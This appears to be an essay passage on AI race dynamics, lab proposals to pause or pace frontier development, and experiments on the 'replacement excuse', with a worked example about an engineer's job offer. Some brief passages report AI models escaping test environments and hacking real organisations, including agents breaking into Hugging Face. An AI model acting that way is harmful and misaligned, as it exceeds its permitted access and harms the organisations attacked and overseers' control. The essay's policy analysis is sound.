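More teams raise the risk here because each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful, and because the best two are usually closer in skill. Information about rivals raises the risk because a leader that sees one close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Large differences in skill between teams can reduce the risk, because cutting precautions then gains a team too little to be worthwhile.

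When the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80 per cent at an enmity of 1, 50 per cent at 0.4 and zero at 0.2. A team that believes a rival's victory would be terrible therefore takes more risk to prevent it, even if the rival would have been just as careful.

The model leaves out several things that might make a race safer. Its teams can't make agreements, and only the winner's safety level determines the risk. A real company might discover a safety method that its competitors adopt, as Amodei hopes, and the race might not end with a single winner. The model is useful for showing why joining a race to make it safer can have the opposite effect, but less useful for estimating the size of that effect.

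### Anthropic's offer in June

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on the effects of AI, set out its position on pausing in *When AI builds itself*. The paper reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems. The concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened but might happen before most institutions were ready.

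Anthropic thought slowing AI development would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. One lab could pause immediately, but that would accomplish much less. It would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing. If a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe.

Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause its own development if there were a system for verifying slowdowns around the world and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said such an agreement would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The labs would have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a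 lab that secretly carried on could take the lead.

These are serious difficulties, but the offer is also less firm than it may sound. "We expect that we would" is a prediction, and four months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The offer also didn't specify which developers would have to join or how much they would have to slow down, which another lab would need to know before accepting.

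A lab could make a firmer offer by signing an agreement that takes effect only once every competitor it names has signed too. The lab would lose almost nothing by signing first, because it would not have to slow down until they had all signed. In a stag hunt, that might be enough to get them all to sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need inspections and penalties, and competition law might forbid it without government approval.

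### The staff statement in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed for such a slowdown.

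The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the statement easier to sign for people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

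The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Musk's company xAI was notably absent. Willison later put the total number of signatories at 1,324.

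OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools under the US government's leadership. Both would support a joint slowdown, but neither promised to slow down if the others refused.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, thought the wording much too mild. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this, but thought stronger wording would have lost too many signatures.

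The staff's statement had some political effect. Within a week, Congressman Josh Gottheimer had backed it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The statement was not his only reason, as he also cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

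### From statements to limits

After its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI paused some of its work. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a generational leap.

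Days later, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This step is useful even when one company takes it alone, because a rival can't rely on a promise to slow down until someone can check it.

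He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the extra time would be of little use, because the models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

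Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could protect a company that is already ahead. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leading company set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

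The US government did not impose a stop. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

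### What the labs could measure

Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

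Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the company's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

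Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's curve. He welcomed the proposal and said that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining and does not capture what it gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

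That gain can be large. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general ability and GPT-4o scored 127. A lab that had reached its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

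Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a limit on loss would be good but other proposals were better. They worried that labs could game the limit, for example by building a very capable model that is bad at predicting some trivial feature of text. They thought it could still be part of a larger system.

Inspectors could instead check how labs use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and move much of it away from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

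Such checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) feared that this undermined plans to verify an international agreement by monitoring large clusters of chips, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

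Publishing measurements also carries a risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know how close their rivals are take more risks. But labs need the same information to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. If they publish it and never reach an agreement, they may only learn how little time they can spare for safety.

### What one lab could achieve by stopping

A lab that stops alone may still change what other people do. Anyone can sign a statement, but it would be hard to accuse a company of exaggerating for publicity if it gave up billions in revenue because it thought its next model was too dangerous. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic might have prompted governments to act. Even the resignation of a single employee, Coxon, who had been at the company for a few months, got the attention of several senators.

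A pause could also weaken the belief that nobody will stop. If each lab thinks the others are too competitive to slow down, seeing one of them pause should make it less sure of that, and in a stag hunt even a modest change in belief can be enough for others to pause too. The pausing lab could say exactly under what conditions it would resume, and invite its rivals to pause on the same terms.

Suppose a lab's pause would raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if nobody followed, because a less careful rival would take the lead. If the pause led to a general slowdown, it would lower the risk by 20 points. The lab should then pause if the chance of a general slowdown is above about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a pause could be worthwhile even if it would probably fail. Anthropic's remark about the front-runner covers only the case in which nobody follows,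 and the company gives no estimate of how likely that is.

The labs may also exaggerate how far a short pause would set them back. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development during the summer and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models for nineteen days in June, and three months later Karpf thought it was winning the race. Both stoppages were partial and brief, so they don't show that a lab could survive a year-long pause.

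A long pause would be much riskier. Customers would move to other labs, as the Pentagon did within a day of its break with Anthropic, and staff and investors might follow. The lab would then have less money for safety research and less influence over any agreement. Its rivals might use the pause to pull ahead, or tell politicians that the lab had stopped because it was losing. If the lab had been two months ahead, stopping might delay the first dangerous system by only two months, and a less careful company would then build it.

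A lab can reduce these risks by pausing for a fixed period when it has a specific use for the time. It could stop training larger models for two months, keep selling its existing ones, and publish the terms on which it would extend the pause. If nobody responded, it would have lost two months. But a pause this short would be less alarming, and the public might mistake it for an ordinary delay.

### What a company has to show before it races

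A company that says it has to race should name the rival it fears. "China" and "someone less careful" are too vague for the company to measure the rival's progress or negotiate with it. If the company names a particular lab, other people can check whether that lab is still competing. The scientists at Los Alamos worked for a long time without knowing whether Germany was still trying to build a bomb.

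The company also has to estimate how far behind the rival is, since that determines how much time it can spend on safety. With a year's lead, fear of the rival can't justify skipping a test that takes a month. That fear might justify skipping the test if the lead is only two weeks, but then the company can't be confident of winning even if it skips the test.

The lab then has to show that its rival would be worse by enough to justify racing. Suppose that a lab working at full speed has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first, and that its system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for the rival's. The total risk of catastrophe is then 21 per cent. If the lab spends longer on safety, its own system's risk falls to 15 per cent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 70 per cent. The total risk is now 19.5 per cent, so the lab should slow down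 even though the rival's system is twice as dangerous as its own. Racing would be safer only if the rival's system had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Finally, the company should have tried to reach an agreement. It could publish the limit it would accept, name the rivals that would have to accept it too, and list the inspections it would allow. If a rival turned down terms that specific, the company would have evidence that the rival will not stop. If the company has never made such an offer, it is only guessing that its rivals will not stop, and they may be racing because they have made the same guess about it.

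## How to tell a sound argument from a convenient one

An engineer who wants a lab job, or a company that wants to keep competing, has an interest in believing that someone else would do the same thing anyway. Experimental economists call this justification for a selfish act the replacement excuse. They have tested how readily people use it by offering them money to cause small but real harms.

### A mouse or ten euros

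The experiments built on a 2013 study by the German economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They offered students €10 each to let a laboratory gas a healthy young mouse, and 46 per cent accepted. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of sellers were willing at least once to settle for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

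In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir pointed out that the students deciding alone had chosen only once, while the traders had ten chances to give in. They separated the effect of trading from the effect of repeated chances in an experiment with 666 people, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient. The table shows how many people were willing, at least once, to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

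| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, but the market had no detectable effect. Part of the increase arose because ten decisions gave people ten opportunities to give in. But people's typical choices were also more selfish over ten rounds, with about 57 per cent usually accepting 10 francs or less in both settings. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. A lab employee who faces a similar decision with every new model might do the same.

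The 2013 experiment did not test the replacement excuse, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) compared 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse with 128 students in groups of eight. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one student took €10, so no student could save them by refusing alone. Of the students deciding individually, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Students who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take it. Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14 per cent would refuse whatever they expected the others to do.

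All the mice in the groups died, but the excuse had little to do with that. If the students in groups had refused as often as those deciding alone, all eight members would still have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. The students who relied on the excuse were also right. Given how often people took the money, the chance that a student's seven companions would all refuse was about 0.2 per cent, and most students overestimated it. (The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratory would otherwise have gassed them all, but the students learned this only afterwards.)

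A second experiment, in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer, gave similar results. People in groups became more selfish when they repeated the choice. When they chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2016) also let 110 students choose how likely their mouse was to die. A student who chose 30 per cent received 30 per cent of €20, and never found out what happened to the mouse. About 32 per cent chose a probability between 0 and 100 per cent. They took longer to decide than the others, and reported more remorse than those who had their mouse killed for certain. Some people seem to find a harm easier to accept if they can't be sure they caused it. An engineer who never asks how quickly the lab could fill her post can remain similarly unsure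 whether she is contributing to a harm.

### Markets and social norms

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, studied the excuse in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The profit on each trade shrank as trading went on, until the last buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. They ran three kinds of market, with 100 people in each.

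| Most that one person could trade | Amount traded, compared with purely selfish traders | People who tried to trade for the last 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit out of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units out of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| All 15 units | 99% | 83% |

When each person had a limit, anyone who held back reduced the total, because nobody else could use their allowance. Without a limit, someone else could make any trade that a conscientious person turned down. Removing the limit changed what people did, even though people in all three kinds of market rated such trades, on average, as about equally inappropriate.

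Of the people who had put an above-average value on the donation, 72 per cent also tried to trade for the last 20 cents, which suggests that the totals didn't come from a few ruthless traders making most of the trades. In another treatment, Ziegler and colleagues showed some people the results of an earlier session in which many had traded, and showed others a session in which nobody had traded at the same stage. Among those who moved first, 70 per cent tried to trade after seeing that many had traded, compared with 44 per cent after seeing that nobody had. The expectation that others will trade can become self-fulfilling, because people who act on it give others a reason to trade too.

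Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more hopeful in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. They ran experiments in which a competitor might take a profitable deal that someone refused on ethical grounds. Their 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use the replacement excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm, they were more selfish under threat of replacement. The published version is more cautious, saying only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

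The traders in the vaccine market broke a norm, so having one is not always enough. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) calls the results so far mixed. Neither result is reassuring about AI, because people have not agreed that capabilities work is wrong, and without a clear norm there is less to stop them from acting on the excuse.

*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which is closer to everyday life. In it, 2,408 German adults chose between a cheaper product and one that caused lower carbon emissions. One in five had a choice put into effect, as either cash or a donation that cut emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't buy the cheaper product, someone else might. Reading this raised the share who chose the cheaper product by 7.2 percentage points for a shirt and 6.7 for a flight,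 but had no clear effect for apples.

However, the excuse did not work significantly better than neutral information that other customers could also buy the products. The excuse that the product might go to waste had a larger effect, of 8 to 12 points. A lab that has just spent $100 million training a model may find that excuse tempting too.

### From students to lab staff

These experiments show that the excuse can change what people do, though usually by a modest amount. About a fifth of the students who took the money in groups seem to have done so because of the group, and the rest would have taken it anyway. Similarly, a lab employee who says that someone else would do the job may have joined for other reasons.

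The size of the effect among AI staff is hard to estimate. Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who had a few minutes to decide about a few euros, and they knew exactly what harm they would do and under what rule. AI staff may have months to decide and hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake, and many do not think their work is harmful. The larger sums might make the excuse more tempting, while the extra time might help people see through it or come up with a better one.

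The mouse and donation experiments tested only the no-difference claim. A mouse dies whoever takes the money, so no participant could claim to be keeping out someone worse. The worse-substitute claim may be more tempting, because it lets people think of the profitable choice as a public service.

There is little evidence that participants fooled themselves about what others would do. In both the cancer-charity and vaccine experiments, observers with nothing to gain made much the same predictions as the people deciding. But it is easier to predict how students will respond to €10 than whom a lab will hire and how careful that person will be. With so little information, the engineer could pick a convenient answer without noticing.

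### Signs of an excuse

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) propose in *If not me, then who?* that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome if that person would have been harder to replace. If so, the engineer looks best when she is easy to replace in anything harmful and hard to replace in anything good. She should check whether she has described herself this way.

Suppose an applicant is considering a job at an AI lab that would do 10 units of harm but let her prevent 4 units by giving safety advice. She is 90 per cent sure that the lab would otherwise hire someone just as harmful, so she counts only 1 unit of harm against herself. But she credits herself with all 4 units of good, and concludes that taking the job prevents 3 units of harm overall. If her substitute would give equally good advice, she adds only 0.4 units of good, and taking the job does 0.6 units of net harm.

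Using different figures for harm and good can be reasonable. MacAskill's donor, for example, is easy to replace as an engineer but not as a donor. If the engineer knows that her likely substitute's safety advice would prevent only 1 unit of harm, she can count 3.1 units of good. But she needs evidence about that person's conduct, not just a general feeling that she cares more. Christiano's critic noticed a similar inconsistency in how people had defended RLHF.

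An argument is also suspect when nobody can say who the substitute is. In 2016 members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was accused of using British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would supply the weapons "with nothing like the same compunctions". He didn't name any in the passage that Falk and colleagues quote, so nobody could check whether they had suitable weapons to sell or how they had behaved in the past.

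A convenient argument often supports the same decision whatever the facts are. If a lab is ahead, an engineer can say she should join because the leader needs careful staff. If it is behind, she can say that a careful lab must catch up. If the lab improves its safety work, she can say it deserves her help, and if it cuts that work, that it needs her even more. Each of these could be a good reason, but if she would accept all four, she will join whatever the lab does. By contrast, Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he left once he learned that Germany had given up.

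When asked in his interview with Wiblin what level of AI ability should make Anthropic stop, Karnofsky said, speaking only for himself, that it would depend less on ability than on other facts. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in it. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a public halt would lead to regulation or just to ridicule. He named facts that would change his mind, but a company will probably face the unclear cases, and a company that profits from continuing is poorly placed to judge whether stopping would work.

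The engineer should also ask whether every rival could use the same argument. This matters more for the worse-substitute claim than for the no-difference claim, which can be true of all rivals at once, as it nearly was of the three developers. Two labs that are each other's only substitute cannot both be the more careful one, so if the staff of both say they are keeping out someone worse, at least one group is wrong. Neither group can show that it is right by pointing to its good intentions.

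Carlsmith considers a related objection, that a lab should act as it would want every lab to act, and so should stop. He replies that some developers plan to go ahead whatever others do, so one lab's example would not influence them. That reply is fair if the lab using it can name those developers.

### Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he would arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave and could afford for the company's shares to lose value. He admitted that some risk of bias remained. In the discussion, one reader asked why he was taking shares at all. His job was to help decide how Claude should behave, and he might conclude that it was unsafe to train or release a model further. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in that position should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

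Carlsmith agreed that owning shares would create a real conflict of interest. They could distort his judgement, and even if they didn't, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best for the world. Refusing the shares would help a good deal, though someone with only a salary may also be afraid to make trouble.

But he wasn't willing to give up so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, helping his family, perhaps raising children, and being free to choose his next job. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff had to give up shares, capabilities jobs would pay much better by comparison and might draw away researchers who care about both safety and money. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about it, and give them up if he changed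 his mind.

An Anthropic employee who held shares said they hardly affected his decisions. He said he never thought about his own money when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. Someone answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it, but thought other pressures were far stronger. He had a secure, high-status job, enjoyed being in the know, and didn't want to hurt his colleagues' feelings.

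If he is right about that, giving up shares would remove only part of the bias. Another participant sensibly concluded that lab staff should refuse the shares and also have a plan for handling their colleagues' influence. Carlsmith has part of such a plan. He published his main views on AI before he joined, so others can see whether those views change, and he intends to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might persuade him with good arguments.

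Some staff pledge their shares to charity. One Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of his. He said the company adds three dollars for every dollar that early employees give, up to half of their shares, and matches later employees' gifts one for one, up to a quarter. Donors can't get rich from the shares they pledge, but they still have a reason to want the company to do well. For an early employee, a loss of $1 million on pledged shares could cost charities $4 million. Someone who cares about those charities might find that harder to accept than a personal loss.

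Shares can also affect whether other people believe a warning. One participant thought colleagues might listen more closely to someone who stood to lose money alongside them. Outside the company, people often dismiss warnings about AI as marketing, so an employee with no shares would be more convincing.

The reader who questioned Carlsmith had the better case on the precaution, especially for someone whose judgement about safety the lab relies on. Carlsmith's point about relative pay is a reason for the lab to pay such people the same amount in cash, not for them to hold shares. The weak part of his plan is that he himself will decide whether his shares are affecting his judgement, with no deadline for doing so. He could have asked someone outside the company to review this with him before the shares became his.

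### When the convenient argument is true

A self-interested argument may still be true, so a motive is a reason to check the argument more carefully against the facts. An engineer who badly wants the salary could be right that the runner-up is reckless, and the students who took €10 because they thought their group would kill the mice anyway were nearly always right. In another experiment, Holzmann compared markets with one customer to markets shared by two. Total emissions were higher in the shared markets, apparently because one customer bought what the other left.

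Even if someone else would have done the same thing, that may not excuse the person who did it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, went to prison for helping to hide its losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Critics of the labs have motives too. A campaigner may win donations and attention by warning of disaster. Someone who turned down a job at a lab will want to believe the refusal mattered, and may have friends who would be disappointed if they concluded otherwise. Critics can also apply the replaceability argument selectively, for example by blaming a safety researcher for everything her work does to speed up AI while saying others would have done the useful part. The participant who wanted lab staff to plan for their colleagues' influence said AI pessimists should do the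 same, but thought it fair to expect more of people whose company might destroy the world.

An argument needs more checking when the result is close. If the engineer has to be 67 per cent sure of being replaced and puts the chance at 70 per cent, a slight bias could have pushed her estimate over the threshold. If she puts it at 95 per cent on good evidence, she would have to be badly wrong for the answer to change.

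### A checklist

Anyone who is about to rely on the argument can do five things:

- Name the substitute. If you can't find out who it is, list the likely candidates and what each has done in the past, so that you don't compare yourself only with the worst.
- State the substitution chance as a number with a time limit, such as 60 per cent within six months. Then work out how high it would have to be for your conclusion to hold.
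- Write down in advance what would make you stop. Include changes in the substitute as well as in your own work.
- Ask someone with no stake in the answer to look at your reasoning. That rules out the recruiter and your future colleagues, and also friends who campaign against the lab.
- Review the decision on a set date, before any large payment that depends on your staying, with the person who saw your original reasoning.

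### One job offer from start to finish

Suppose a frontier lab offers Ruth, an engineer at a software company, a job leading a team that builds AI agents to carry out tasks on users' computers. She would decide how much access the agents have by default. The job pays twice her current salary, plus $800,000 in shares over four years, a quarter of them after the first year. Ruth thinks such agents are dangerous. She tells herself that she would do 10 units of harm over two years, and that if she declines, the lab is certain to hire someone reckless who would do 30. On those figures, accepting prevents 20 units of harm.

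Ruth first tries to find out who the substitute would be. The recruiter won't tell her, but a former colleague at the lab thinks there are two candidates. One is the team's deputy leader, who kept strict limits on the agents in the last release. The other is a manager at a rival lab whose product had hardly any limits. From their records, she estimates that the deputy would do 12 units of harm and the manager 25, both less than the person she had imagined.

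She then estimates a 50 per cent chance that the lab would appoint the deputy within six months and a 30 per cent chance that it would hire the manager. That leaves a 20 per cent chance that the team would go without a leader and do 4 units of harm. If she declines, the expected harm is 6 + 7.5 + 0.8, or 14.3 units. By this estimate, accepting prevents 4.3 units of harm, about a fifth of what she first thought.

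Ruth notices that she has assumed she would be more careful than the other candidates but no faster, although the lab wants her because her teams finish early. If she would get 30 per cent more done, she would cause 13 units of harm herself, and accepting the job would prevent only 1.3.

She shows her figures to a former manager who now runs a hospital's computer systems. He owns no AI shares and has no strong views about the lab. He doubts that the lab would pass over a deputy who knows the team, and puts the deputy's chance at 60 per cent and the rival manager's at 20. The expected harm from declining is then 7.2 + 5 + 0.8, or 13 units, the same as from accepting. He asks whether she would take the job at her present salary. She isn't sure, which suggests that the money has influenced her more than the risk of the rival manager getting the job.

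Ruth goes back to the lab and asks for written authority over the default limits, so that nobody can loosen them for any customer without her agreement. She estimates that this would reduce the harm she would cause from 13 units to 9. She has decided to decline if the lab refuses, but it agrees. Even on her adviser's figures, accepting now prevents 4 units of harm.

Before signing, she writes down that she will leave if the lab loosens the limits over her objection or moves her to training larger models. She will also reconsider if the rival manager takes another job, because much of the case for accepting depends on keeping him out. She gives her adviser a copy and arranges to meet him eleven months after she starts, a month before she receives her first $200,000 in shares.

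At that meeting, Ruth tells her adviser that the lab has removed the limits for one large customer despite her objection. The rival manager has started his own company and no longer wants the job. Ruth says it is only one customer, she has made other improvements, and the team would struggle without her. Her adviser shows her the note, which reads "any customer". Without the authority she was promised, she is back to doing about 13 units of harm over two years. The deputy, who would almost certainly replace her, would do about 12. She resigns before she receives the shares.
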